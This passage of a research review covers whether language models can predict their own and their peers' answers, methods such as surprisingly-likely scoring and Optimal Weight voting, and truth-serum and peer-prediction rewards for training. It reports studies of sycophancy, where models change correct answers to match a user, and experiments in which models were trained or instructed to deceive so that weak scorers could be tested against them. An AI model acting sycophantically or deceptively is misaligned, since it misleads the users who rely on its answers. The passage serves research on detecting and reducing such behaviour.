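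One weakness is that the correct answer is always "yes", so an instruction that made models more likely to say "yes" would also raise their scores. Another experiment partly addresses this. Nguyen and Salim reduced the weight Llama 3.1 8B gave to the claim's words while answering. Its accuracy in confirming beliefs in false claims rose from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy in recognising the same kind of claim as false fell only from 83% to 80%. A general bias towards "yes" would have lowered accuracy in recognising false claims much more. The other nine models showed smaller, mixed or no effects.

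A model that makes the same mistake when predicting others would estimate low agreement with popular myths and high agreement with unpopular truths. This might partly explain why models' own answers and their predictions about people differed on only 10% of statements in the survey. Researchers could test this by telling models not to judge the claim before predicting how others will answer. If the predictions then moved closer to the actual votes, some of the apparent projection would have been confusion about the task. The gain might be smaller than for stated beliefs, because the user's belief is in the prompt, while a model has to work out what its peers think.

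### Predicting oneself and predicting others

If a model bases its predictions on its own answers, it should be better at predicting itself than at predicting others. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Looking Inward* with models from 2024. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it had to name the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji". A model that would answer "Togo" should say "o". It had to reply without writing out its reasoning.

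Before any special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on that model's behaviour. They tested all of them on kinds of tasks that the training hadn't included.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other |
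|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so greater general ability can't explain both results. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate their own answer internally and then identify the property they were asked about.

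They also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although the new training hadn't included any self-predictions. This is hard to explain if GPT-4o had only memorised facts about itself. But the ability was narrow. The models couldn't predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, and self-prediction training didn't consistently help copies of a model coordinate with each other.

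Simulating its own answer helps a model predict itself, but using that answer to predict a different model is projection. Models may not simulate their own answers reliably without training. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* describes an experiment in which a model sees a multiple-choice question it has answered before, without seeing its old answer. The model is told that the answer was wrong and asked for a different one. A model that could predict its old answer would avoid it. To account for answers that change by chance, a second prompt says instead that the old answer was lost in transmission. Several models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong than when told the answer was lost, but their success was limited, and some may only have made their choices more random.

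*Strangers to Themselves*, from September 2026, tests predictions about broader patterns of behaviour. It covers nine evaluations and nine models, three of which it tests both with and without reasoning. One evaluation measures, for each academic subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user disagrees. The model predicts these rates, and the correlation between the predicted and actual rates shows whether it can identify the subjects where it does this most often.

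For Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation was 0.20 even when the model was given the exact questions. The average behaviour of the other models predicted Llama better, with a correlation of 0.37. The difference is larger over all models and evaluations.

| Prediction of a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Its own forecast, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its own forecast, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
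| Its forecast for "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

The last row has an advantage over the forecasts because it uses measurements. Averaging several forecasts also removes some individual errors, which may explain part of the 0.35. The fairest comparison is between 0.24 and 0.28, where the same model gets the same questions and only the subject of the forecast changes. Asking the model about itself brought no detectable benefit. Its forecasts about itself also matched other models' behaviour (correlation 0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27). These results suggest that the model's forecasts draw on a generic picture of AI assistants.

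In one direct test of projection, six models predicted how well a named model would do on exam questions. Their predictions about another model correlated 0.21 with that model's results and 0.28 with the predictor's own, which suggests that the predictions partly reflected how difficult the questions were for the predictor. But this result comes from the data used to develop the methods, and a related advantage for self-prediction on the same exam questions almost disappeared on the final test data.

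The difference between a model's forecasts for itself and for AI agents in general also didn't predict how its behaviour differed from other models'. *Strangers to Themselves* tested this in four ways and reports correlations from −0.03 to 0.05. A model's expectation that it would give way less often than a typical assistant was therefore little evidence that it would. Working from descriptions alone, models put their own rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points below those of a generic agent. This comparison resembles the belief gap but concerns conduct rather than facts. A model can thus predict that it will behave differently from others without knowing how it actually differs.

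*Looking Inward* and *Strangers to Themselves* measure different abilities, so their apparently conflicting results are compatible. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict a property of a single response. *Strangers to Themselves* mostly uses models without such training and has them predict rates over many situations. It also repeats the single-response training with newer models, and both findings hold up. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting its next response rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, while the correlation between its forecasts from descriptions and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

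*Strangers to Themselves* tentatively suggests that training can teach a model to report something about its answer because the model already computes this when it reads the question. But how often the model gives way over hundreds of conversations isn't present in any single computation. The same reasoning would apply to a vote share, which depends on many respondents whose answers the predictor never computes.

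There is still some disagreement about what the training results mean. Binder and colleagues regard the advantage of self-prediction as evidence of introspection, because a second model trained on the same examples couldn't match it. *Strangers to Themselves* treats the average behaviour of many other models as a stronger comparison than one imitator with limited training data. When it repeats the training, it compares accuracy with always guessing the most common answer, which was right 43% of the time for Llama. This doesn't settle whether the average of other models could have predicted individual responses as well as the trained model did.

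For broader behaviour, measurements of the other models were clearly more useful than any model's predictions. They worked especially well for the share of exam questions a model gets right in each subject, where the correlation was 0.83. The models largely scored lower in the same subjects, and only about 4% of the reliably measured variation was specific to one model.

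## Estimating peer answers from probabilities and answer records

If models predict their peers' answers badly, researchers can instead calculate the expected answers from the probabilities a model gives to different texts, or from a record of how a panel answered many other questions. Neither method requires a model to state a forecast, so poor verbal forecasts don't affect the results.

### Surprisingly likely answers

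Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, adapted the idea to a single model, taking inspiration from the peer truth serum, which pays people for reports that nobody can check, such as pollution readings. It pays people whose reading matches someone else's, and pays more if that reading is rare at similar locations. Participants make no predictions, because the other reports show which readings are common.

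Goel treats the sources in a model's training data as the peers. An answer *r* to a question *q* gets the score

τ(*r*, *q*) = P(*r* | *q*) / P(*r* | "?").

Each answer's ratio is the probability that the model continues the question with that answer, divided by the probability that it continues a bare question mark with the same answer. The answer with the highest ratio is the "surprisingly likely" one.

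One of Goel's examples is the question of which Dutch city houses the government. The answer is The Hague, but Amsterdam is larger and better known. The probabilities below are invented.

| Answer | After the question | After "?" alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 6% | 0.04% | 150 |
| The Hague | 4% | 0.01% | 400 |
| I have no comment | 1% | 0.1% | 10 |

Amsterdam is the most probable answer, but The Hague has the highest ratio, because the question raises its probability the most.

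The ratio corrects for how common an answer is in general. If many texts wrongly call Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania, the question makes "Philadelphia" much more likely, and dividing by the word's general frequency may not be enough to correct for that. The original surprisingly popular rule (SP) instead uses panel members' predictions of how many people will make that particular mistake.

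Goel tested the ratio on TruthfulQA's 817 questions, using GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 models that had not been trained as assistants. The benchmark supplies several correct and incorrect answers to each question, and each method selected one.

| Model | Most probable answer | Most probable, adjusted for length | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 36% | 36% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 34% | 54% | 58% |
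| LLaMA-2 13B | 43% | 55% | 59% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 37% | 51% | 58% |

The largest gain was 24 percentage points, for LLaMA-2 7B. But long answers tend to have low probabilities because each extra token lowers them, and adjusting for length alone raised this model's score by 20 points, so the ratio added only four more. Length doesn't explain the gain for GPT-2 XL.

The average question has 7.6 answers, about 3.5 of them correct, so a random choice would be right roughly 46% of the time. Choosing the most probable answer did worse than that for every model in the table, and the ratio brought GPT-2 XL only a little above it. Goel also noticed that accuracy on TruthfulQA seemed to improve further when a low general probability counted more in an answer's favor, even though this meant almost ignoring the question. Correct answers in this benchmark are apparently more unusual as text than incorrect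 ones, which probably explains some of the ratio's success.

Two other benchmarks provide a partial check, though both test common sense rather than factual knowledge. Using the ratio raised accuracy in choosing endings for short stories by 5 to 9 points, and changed accuracy on questions about plausible causes and effects by between −1 and +4 points.

On TruthfulQA, the ratio corrected 313 of LLaMA-2 7B's wrong answers and made 120 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rose from 4% to 74% on questions that invite confusion between people, but fell from 75% to 8% in the misinformation category, from 44% to 6% on questions that depend on the current time, and from 86% to 29% on logical falsehoods.

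In many of the categories where the ratio did worse, the benchmark's correct answer is "I have no comment". This reply fits almost any question, so no particular question makes it much more likely, as in the third row of the first table. The logical falsehoods category includes questions such as "Are all real numbers real numbers?" A false reply that repeats those words is improbable, but it would be far less probable without the question, so it can still have a high ratio. Goel suggests setting a minimum probability for answers, which would require tuning.

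No one appears to have published a repeat of this TruthfulQA test on recent models, but the ratio is still in use. Its logarithm is known as pointwise mutual information (PMI). *OLMES* (2024), a standard for evaluating language models, specifies PMI for three multiple-choice benchmarks, with "Answer:" in place of the question mark. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) includes it among three ways of scoring options because it removes a model's bias towards options that are likely whatever the question. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested PMI on models that answer questions about images. It found that PMI helped when the correct option was the shorter one and hurt when it was the longer one, with average gains that were small or negative.

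A related method divides each option's probability by an estimate of its fame, based on Wikipedia page views. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested this on 22 open models and report gains of up to 54.1 points. But in the hardest version of their test, all three wrong options are more famous than the right one, so always choosing the least famous option would score 100%.

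Replacing random wrong options with famous ones lowered accuracy by 6 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but didn't noticeably lower it for the four open models with detailed results. Famous wrong options therefore seem to mislead some models, but by much less than the largest gain suggests. The correction also requires token probabilities, which most closed-model companies don't provide.

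### Predicting one model from another's answers

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, need only the models' final answers. Their paper first appeared in October 2025, and they revised it in May 2026. They collect the answers of *N* models to many questions with *K* options each, and shuffle the options so that no letter is correct more often than another. They then estimate how likely model *i* is to answer *s* when model *j* answers *t*:

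P(*Aᵢ* = *s* | *Aⱼ* = *t*) = (questions where *i* answered *s* and *j* answered *t*) / (questions where *j* answered *t*).

If model *j* chose option A on 1,000 questions and model *i* also chose A on 560 of them, the estimated probability that *i* chooses A when *j* does is 56%. Calculating this doesn't require an answer key.

For a new vote, Ai and colleagues predict each model's answer from the answers of every other model and average these predictions. Adding up the averages gives the expected number of votes for an answer, *E*(*s*). With *V*(*s*) as its actual votes, the SP score is

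SP(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − *E*(*s*).

This is a surprise gap measured in votes, but the expectation comes from how often two models agree in general rather than from how many models will answer this particular question wrongly. Results for this version of SP therefore don't test what models could achieve by predicting their peers' answers to each question.

### A worked example with three models

Suppose model X is right on 90% of three-option questions, models Y and Z are each right on 60%, and their errors are independent. X and Y are both right on 54% of questions and make the same mistake on 2%, so they agree on 56%. X and Z also agree on 56%, while Y and Z agree on 44%.

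On a new question, X answers A, Y answers B and Z answers C. A majority vote is tied, but the other rules aren't.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual votes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected votes | 1.06 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SP score | −0.06 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Inverse Surprising Popularity score | +0.03 | −0.015 | −0.015 |
| Optimal Weight total | 2.89 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

X, the best model, agrees with the other models more often than they agree with each other, so its answer has the most expected votes. The surprisingly popular (SP) method subtracts expected votes from actual votes, and therefore rejects X's answer.

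**Optimal Weight** (OW) gives each model a weight based on its accuracy *xᵢ*, adds the weights behind each answer, and picks the answer with the highest total. The weight is

*wᵢ* = ln[(*K* − 1) · *xᵢ* / (1 − *xᵢ*)].

X gets ln 18 = 2.89, and Y and Z each get ln 3 = 1.10. A model that guesses at random gets zero. Ai and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the answers is more accurate on average if errors are independent given the truth. In the example, A has a 75% chance of being correct.

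OW uses the models' accuracies, and measuring those normally requires an answer key. Ai and colleagues estimate them in two ways. OW-L searches for the accuracies that best reproduce the observed agreement rates. With three models, one can do this by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, X's agreement is 0.34 with Y and 0.34 with Z, and Y's agreement with Z is 0.16. X's skill on the same scale is √(0.34 × 0.34 / 0.16) = 0.85, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. OW-I treats the answers chosen by Inverse Surprising Popularity as a provisional key and counts how often each model matches them.

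**Inverse Surprising Popularity** (ISP) replaces each model's actual answer with the answers it didn't give. For example, Y answered B, and from this SP predicts a 22% chance that X would answer A. ISP instead averages the chance if Y had answered A (56%) and the chance if Y had answered C (22%), which gives 39%. It repeats this for every pair of models, adds up the averages for each answer as SP does with its predictions, and subtracts each sum from that answer's actual votes. The answer with the highest result wins.

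With shuffled options, the whole calculation reduces to

ISP(*s*) = *V*(*s*) + *E*(*s*) / (*K* − 1) − *N* / (*K* − 1).

ISP therefore adds credit for expected votes, whereas SP subtracts them. ISP still differs from reversed SP, the method that scored 80% on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Suppose X answers A while Y and Z answer B. The SP scores are −0.06 for A, +0.78 for B and −0.72 for C, so reversed SP would pick C, which no model chose. ISP, SP and the majority vote would all pick B.

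OW picks A here because X's weight of 2.89 exceeds Y and Z's combined weight of 2.20. With only three models, OW can overrule a pair only if the third model outweighs the other two combined, and then it follows that model on every question. Over all possible votes in the example, SP is right 80.4% of the time, a majority vote with random tie-breaking 82.4%, ISP 86.4%, and OW 90%, the same as X alone.

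### What the theorem covers

Ai and colleagues prove this ordering of SP, majority voting and ISP for a quantity they call the expected advantage. For a majority vote, the advantage of the correct answer is its number of votes minus *N*/*K*, the number it would get by chance. For SP and ISP, it is the correct answer's score. If every model does at least as well as chance and errors are independent given the truth, ISP's expected advantage is at least as large as majority voting's, which is at least as large as SP's. In the example, the expected advantage is 1.26 for ISP, 1.10 for majority voting and 0.77 for SP.

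This is because the records of competent models predict more votes than chance for the correct answer, and SP subtracts all of these predicted votes. But the theorem is about the average margin, so it doesn't guarantee that a majority vote is right more often than SP. A rule could have a larger average margin because it wins easy questions by more votes, and still choose correctly less often.

The assumptions also exclude the cases for which Prelec and colleagues designed the original rule, such as the question about Philadelphia, which misleads most of the panel. Ai and colleagues extend their proof to questions of varying difficulty, but the correct answer must still be at least as likely as any wrong one on every question.

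Shared errors can also make less accurate models appear more accurate. Suppose Y and Z are still right only 60% of the time but make many of the same mistakes and agree on 80% of questions. If each still agrees with X on 56% of questions, the same calculation gives an estimated accuracy of 89% for Y and Z and about 60% for X.

### Results on three datasets

Ai and colleagues tested the rules on three datasets. Only the first, 109,820 MMLU questions, tests factual knowledge. The second is 56,380 pairs of chatbot replies from UltraFeedback, where the task is to choose the better reply. The third is 11,785 cases from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers. For these, the models had to predict whether a woman would listen to her next message for at least ten seconds.

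These are the results for a panel of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4.

| Rule | UltraFeedback | MMLU | Maternal health |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 72.25% | 88.26% | 84.60% |
| Majority vote | 72.21% | 89.32% | 85.24% |
| ISP | 73.26% | 90.01% | 85.78% |
| OW-L and OW-I | 73.66% | 90.37% | 85.78% |
| Best single model | 73.14% | 91.02% | 85.32% |

The new rules beat the majority vote by 0.5 to 1.5 points. On MMLU, OW corrected 1,821 of the majority's wrong answers but made 659 of its correct answers wrong, so the improvement is real but small. The best single model was still more accurate, though someone without an answer key wouldn't know which model that was.

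Ai and colleagues also formed 15 other panels by swapping strong models for weaker ones from the same families. Over all panels and datasets, OW-L beat the majority vote in 47 of 48 comparisons, and OW-I and ISP each did so in 46. The largest gain was 14.2 points, on the maternal-health data, where OW-L scored 84.30% and the majority vote 70.10%. OW-I, which is supposed to estimate the same weights as OW-L, scored only 68.53% with the same panel. OW-L got exactly 84.30% with all four panels that contained both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Phi-4, which suggests that its answers came from one model, probably Phi-4. Picking out the best model without an answer key is useful, but it isn't the same as combining information from several models.

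SP scored lower than the majority vote with all 16 panels on MMLU but higher with 15 of 16 on UltraFeedback. The UltraFeedback results are puzzling because, with four models, two options and perfectly shuffled records, a majority vote that breaks ties at random should score halfway between SP and ISP. Under those conditions, neither method can overturn a 3–1 vote, and the two must choose opposite sides in every 2–2 tie. In Ai and colleagues' simulation, the majority vote did score about halfway between them, at 85.1%, compared with 79.9% for SP and 90.5% for ISP. But with one UltraFeedback panel, SP scored 72.07% and ISP 72.09%, both more than two points above the majority vote.

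A preference for certain answer letters could explain this. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose option A in 76% of the maternal-health cases, and Ai and colleagues saw such preferences in weaker models on the other datasets too. SP and ISP both give less credit to a vote for a letter that a model usually picks. Some of their gains may come from this correction, which has little to do with how well one model's answer predicts another's.

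The most relevant test of shared errors uses 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong option. All three rules failed on at least three-quarters of these questions. The majority vote was right on 17.2%, ISP on 18.7% and OW on 24.8%. The selection puts the majority vote at a disadvantage, because it can be right only when a 2–2 tie is broken in favor of the correct option.

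### What computed and asked predictions show about beliefs

A prediction is a meta-belief in the operational sense only if the model itself produces it when asked what others would answer. Ai and colleagues describe their conditional probabilities as one model's estimate of another's answer, but the researchers calculate that estimate from answer records, and could do the same for any set of devices that output letters. A high SP or ISP score therefore doesn't show whether a model can predict its peers' answers, and the records can't be used to measure a belief gap.

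| Source of the prediction | What it requires | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | A reply about a named peer group | The model's stated expectation for this question |
| Token probabilities | Access to the model's probabilities | How strongly the question favours a text |
| Answer records | A panel's answers to many questions | How often two models agree |

A model's own token probabilities do not reliably predict its answers. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), three models received 128 false statements about each of several facts and then answered questions. Llama gave the planted false answer to a question about a city 17 times, and in ten of these cases the true answer had the higher probability score. The same happened five times with Gemma and once with Qwen. In these cases, a researcher would have drawn opposite conclusions about the model's belief from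 the scores alone and from the replies alone.

One can also ask a model for the probabilities in the ratio. *PromptNCE* (2026) develops five prompting methods for estimating PMI and compares the results with values derived from human data. Such prompting would make Goel's approach possible with closed models, but the estimates again depend on the model's ability to state accurate probabilities.

Computed predictions can serve as a baseline for the predictions a model gives when asked. If a model's predictions of a peer's answers were more accurate than predictions based on answer records, the model would have an expectation about the particular question, which the records don't contain.

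## Training models with rewards based on peers' answers

The theory behind the Bayesian truth serum assumes that respondents want a high score. A language model gains nothing from a high score when it is only answering questions, but training can provide an incentive. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's replies and adjusts the model so that it gives high-scoring kinds of reply more often. If the score depends on how a reply compares with peers' replies, the program doesn't need an answer key.

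Mistakes also matter more in training than in a vote, because rewarding a wrong answer makes the model more likely to give it again, while a vote leaves the models unchanged.

### A truth serum as a reward

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the Bayesian truth serum to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to adapt its answers to what the user seems to believe. They asked a model each true-or-false question 64 times, along with a user's opinion. One question is whether Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia (it is), and the user says, "I am from Erdenet and Erdenet is the capital."

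Each response must contain some reasoning, an answer, and a prediction, from 0 to 100, of the percentage of people who would say "true". The 64 responses to a question form the panel. Each response receives an information score for its answer and a prediction score for its percentage, as in Prelec's formula with α = 1.

Suppose 48 of the 64 responses say "true", 16 say "false", and all 64 predict that 60% will say "true". The information score is log(0.75 / 0.60) = 0.22 for a "true" response and log(0.25 / 0.40) = −0.47 for a "false" one. Every response has the same prediction score, −0.05, and adding it gives rewards of 0.17 for "true" and −0.52 for "false".

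The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Here the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.30, which gives "true" responses an advantage of 0.58 and "false" responses one of −1.73. GRPO makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The calculation never uses the correct answer, so if 48 responses had said "false" and all had predicted 60% for "false", the two advantages would have been swapped.

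### What the theorems cover

Mytsyk and colleagues prove three theorems about this reward, concerning predictions, individual answers and coordinated answers. They treat each response as a respondent whose private opinion is drawn from the model's underlying distribution of answers to the question. The respondents have the same expectations about this distribution, and each opinion is evidence about the others. For partly sycophantic groups, the theorems also assume that each response copies the user's view with a fixed probability, whatever its private opinion.

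Under these assumptions, a response earns the most by predicting the others' answers honestly, even if its own answer is dishonest. An honest answer also earns more on average than one that copies the user, even when some other responses copy the user. The group can't raise its information score by agreeing on a common rule for turning opinions into answers. One dishonest rule, always giving the opposite of one's opinion, earns as much as honesty, but Mytsyk and colleagues expect training to avoid it because models start out close to honest.

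Honest answers are proved to score higher than answers that copy the user's view only for very large groups, and only on average over many questions. Mytsyk and colleagues give an example where the predictions are close to 50% and 90% of the model's private opinions already match the user's view. Always copying the user then gets an information score of 0.59, while honest answers average 0.37. If only 10% of the opinions match the user's view, copying scores −1.61, so honest answers score higher on average when both kinds of question are equally common.

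The theorems compare expected rewards and don't prove that training will reduce sycophancy. An "honest" answer here is one that reports the model's own opinion, which can be false.

### Less sycophancy, for unclear reasons

For the main experiment, Mytsyk and colleagues used 1,000 questions they had drafted with ChatGPT and checked. They trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on 800 of them and tested it on 100. They measured sycophancy by how often the model's answer changed when the user's opinion was added. That rate fell from 23% to 4% after training, and accuracy with the opinion rose from 80% to 93%. Accuracy without the opinion fell by 2 points.

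They also trained the same model with other rewards and methods. The table shows results for a prompt that asks only for an answer.

| Training signal | Change in sycophancy | Change in accuracy with user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian truth serum | −19.0 points | +13 points |
| Information score only | +24.5 points | −29 points |
| Prediction score only | −13.6 points | +11 points |
| Peer truth serum | −15.0 points | +14 points |
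| Robust Bayesian truth serum | +11.3 points | −13 points |
| Reward for correct answers | −18.0 points | +17 points |
| Supervised training on correct answers | −23.0 points | +22 points |

The truth serum worked about as well as a reward for correct answers, even though it uses no answer key. Supervised training did slightly better with about one-eightieth of the computation, so the truth serum is mainly useful when correct answers are unavailable.

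It is less clear why the truth serum worked. With the information score alone, nothing kept the predictions accurate, and the model gave the same answer to almost everything. The prediction score alone reduced sycophancy substantially, even though it doesn't depend on which answer a response gives. The peer truth serum also reduced it substantially, without using any predictions. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that rewarding rarer answers more helps, but acknowledge that this doesn't explain why the prediction score worked.

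Some of the supposed sycophancy may come from the model misreading the question. In the responses about Mongolia that Mytsyk and colleagues print, the model correctly reasons that Ulaanbaatar is the capital and that the user is wrong, then answers "false". They interpret this as following the user, but the model may be judging the user's statement, which is false, instead of the question. Their example about prenatal vitamins has the same pattern. Training could correct this mix-up without changing how much the model defers to users. Counting changed answers separately for questions whose correct answer is "true" and those whose correct answer is "false" would help check this, because rejecting a user's false statement gives the wrong answer only when the correct answer is "true".

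The results for other models are weaker. On the same test, sycophancy rose slightly for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. It fell by 9 points for Phi-3, but Mytsyk and colleagues had to choose that version of the model by hand, using the correct answers, because the automatically chosen version had settled on a single answer. In a separate test with five rounds of pressure, all five models held their position for longer on average, significantly so in the statistical sense for three. Each configuration was trained only once.

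### Scoring an answer by what it helps predict

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, describe a different reward that doesn't require the models to state predictions. It is based on the idea that a well-informed person can often guess what a less informed one will say, but not the other way round.

In slides for the ICLR conference, Qiu and colleagues give the example of a circle of radius 1 that rolls once around a circle of radius 3. Most people would say that the small circle turns three times, but the answer is four. Someone who knows this can probably guess that others will say three, while someone who believes the answer is three is unlikely to predict that anyone will say four. So one could judge two people by how well each predicts the other's answer. But people could cheat by predicting honestly while answering at random, because nobody can predict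 random answers.

The solution is to collect only answers and let a separate model, called the expert, make the predictions. The expert estimates how likely one participant, the target, is to give a certain answer, first without and then with the answer of another participant, the source. The source's score is

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

This is peer-prediction scoring. A source scores well if its answer makes the target's answer easier to predict.

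In the earlier example about the capital of Pennsylvania, people who answered "Harrisburg" expected 80% of others to say "Philadelphia", and people who answered "Philadelphia" expected 95%. An expert with the same expectations would give "Philadelphia" a probability of 94.1% before seeing a source's answer.

| Source's answer | Target's answer | Probability without source | Probability with source | Source's score |
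|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrisburg | Harrisburg | 5.9% | 20% | +1.22 |
| Harrisburg | Philadelphia | 94.1% | 80% | −0.16 |
| Philadelphia | Harrisburg | 5.9% | 5% | −0.16 |
| Philadelphia | Philadelphia | 94.1% | 95% | +0.01 |

If 80% of targets say "Philadelphia", a source that says "Harrisburg" scores 0.2 × 1.22 − 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.11 on average, compared with −0.02 for one that says "Philadelphia". The correct answer scores higher even though most targets give the wrong one, because agreement on a rare answer adds much more to the score than agreement on a common one.

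Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all participants and experts share the same prior expectations, and that no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. If their expectations differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts from the same population and the differences are bounded.

In practice, the answers are long texts with reasoning. The expert sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers, followed by the new question. The program then calculates the probability the expert assigns to the target's exact text. The expert makes the predictions, so the participants' scores don't measure their own beliefs about their peers.

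### A small expert for a larger model

Qiu and colleagues first damaged Llama-3.1-8B by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers, then tried to restore its truthfulness. They had four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, answer 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas. SmolLM-135M, about one-sixtieth the size of Llama, was the expert. They then trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers to prefer the high-scoring one.

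This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Qiu and colleagues also tried having a model grade the answers directly, but even a grader with 7 billion parameters restored less accuracy than the tiny expert. The result shows that a weak model can supply a useful training signal, but the task was favourable, because three of the four copies were meant to answer correctly and the damaged model had been able to do so before. Much of the training may have consisted of picking out those three copies' answers and teaching the model to imitate them.

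Qiu and colleagues then varied the size of the expert and tested whether its scores could distinguish honest participants from those told to deceive. The scores generally distinguished them better as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger. Direct grading did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times larger than the grader.

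Their explanation compares the expert to a juror. A witness's testimony makes little difference to a capable juror, who can work out the answer alone, but a weaker juror has to rely on it, so honest testimony helps more and misleading testimony does more damage.

The trend is uneven. For one comparison, the table shows how often an honest copy of Qwen2.5-7B scored higher than a deceptive copy on the same questions.

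| Expert | Honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.1% |

The scores also indicate correctness less reliably than honesty. In a test with four participant models, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 when the expert was a 0.5B model, but −0.16 when it was a 7B model. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by testing candidates on a few tasks with known answers, so the method still needs a small answer key.

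### When peers share a false belief

Under both methods, peers who believe the same falsehood could reward each other for repeating it. Qiu and colleagues' theorems don't rule this out, because Qiu and colleagues define honesty as reporting one's own answer, whether or not it is true. Mytsyk and colleagues say that if a model's beliefs were wrong, their reward would preserve the error.

The truth serum's rewards depend heavily on the predictions. Suppose 60 of 64 responses call the left-brain myth true, and all 64 make the same prediction.

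| Predicted share for "true" | Reward for "true" (60 responses) | Reward for "false" (4 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | +0.13 | −2.00 |
| 97% | −0.05 | +0.72 |

The four correct responses gain only if the group overestimates how many of its members will make the mistake. In the first row, the reward reinforces the myth even though 64% is the share Macdonald and colleagues found among the public. This can happen because Mytsyk and colleagues ask the model about "people on Earth" but compare its prediction with its own 64 responses. They use the human percentage as a stand-in for the model's, which they list as a limitation.

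The mismatch would also encourage the model to project its own answers onto people. In the example, the prediction that earns the most reward is close to 94%, the share of the model's own responses, whatever people believe. A belief gap measured after such training might therefore no longer reveal anything about what the model expects people to say.

If the whole group gives the same wrong answer, there is no correct response to reward. This happened in training with the question about Mongolia. Three of the responses answered "false" and predicted that 95%, 50% and 95% of people would say "true". If these three were the whole group, their rewards would be −0.77, +1.53 and −0.77. The reward would favour the response that predicted the most support for the wrong answer. Once every response predicts complete agreement, all rewards are zero and training on that question stops without correcting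 the error.

After training, SmolLM3-3B still got seven of the 100 test questions wrong when the user gave an opinion. Its answer depended on the opinion in only four cases, so it must have got at least three questions wrong with or without the opinion.

Peer-prediction scoring has a similar weakness when few targets give the correct answer. In the Pennsylvania example, "Harrisburg" outscores "Philadelphia" only if more than about 11% of the targets say "Harrisburg". If they all say "Philadelphia", a source with the correct answer scores −0.16 and one with the wrong answer scores +0.01. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that participants have no incentive to reveal information they know nobody else has. They suggest making the group large and diverse, but call this more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

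Qiu and colleagues came closest to testing a shared false belief when they varied the number of deceptive participants in a group of four. With a 7B expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half the group was deceptive. With a 360M expert, honest answers scored higher when the group was evenly split, and results were mixed when three were deceptive. But the researchers told each deceptive participant to make up a convincing false answer, and different false answers may not help the expert predict one another. Models that had all learned the same myth would probably be much easier to predict from each other's answers.

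Scores tracked accuracy in some subjects but not in others, which is another reason for caution. Qiu and colleagues found that average scores correlated with average accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but at 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy. Shared misconceptions could explain the negative correlation, but so could differences in how predictable the answers' wording was.

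Neither paper tests claims that all the models sincerely get wrong. Such a test would need questions that have a reliable answer key and that nearly all of the models' responses get wrong in the same way before training. Researchers could then train the models on those questions without the key and see whether the mistake became more or less common.

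## Claims absorbed from training data and errors that models share

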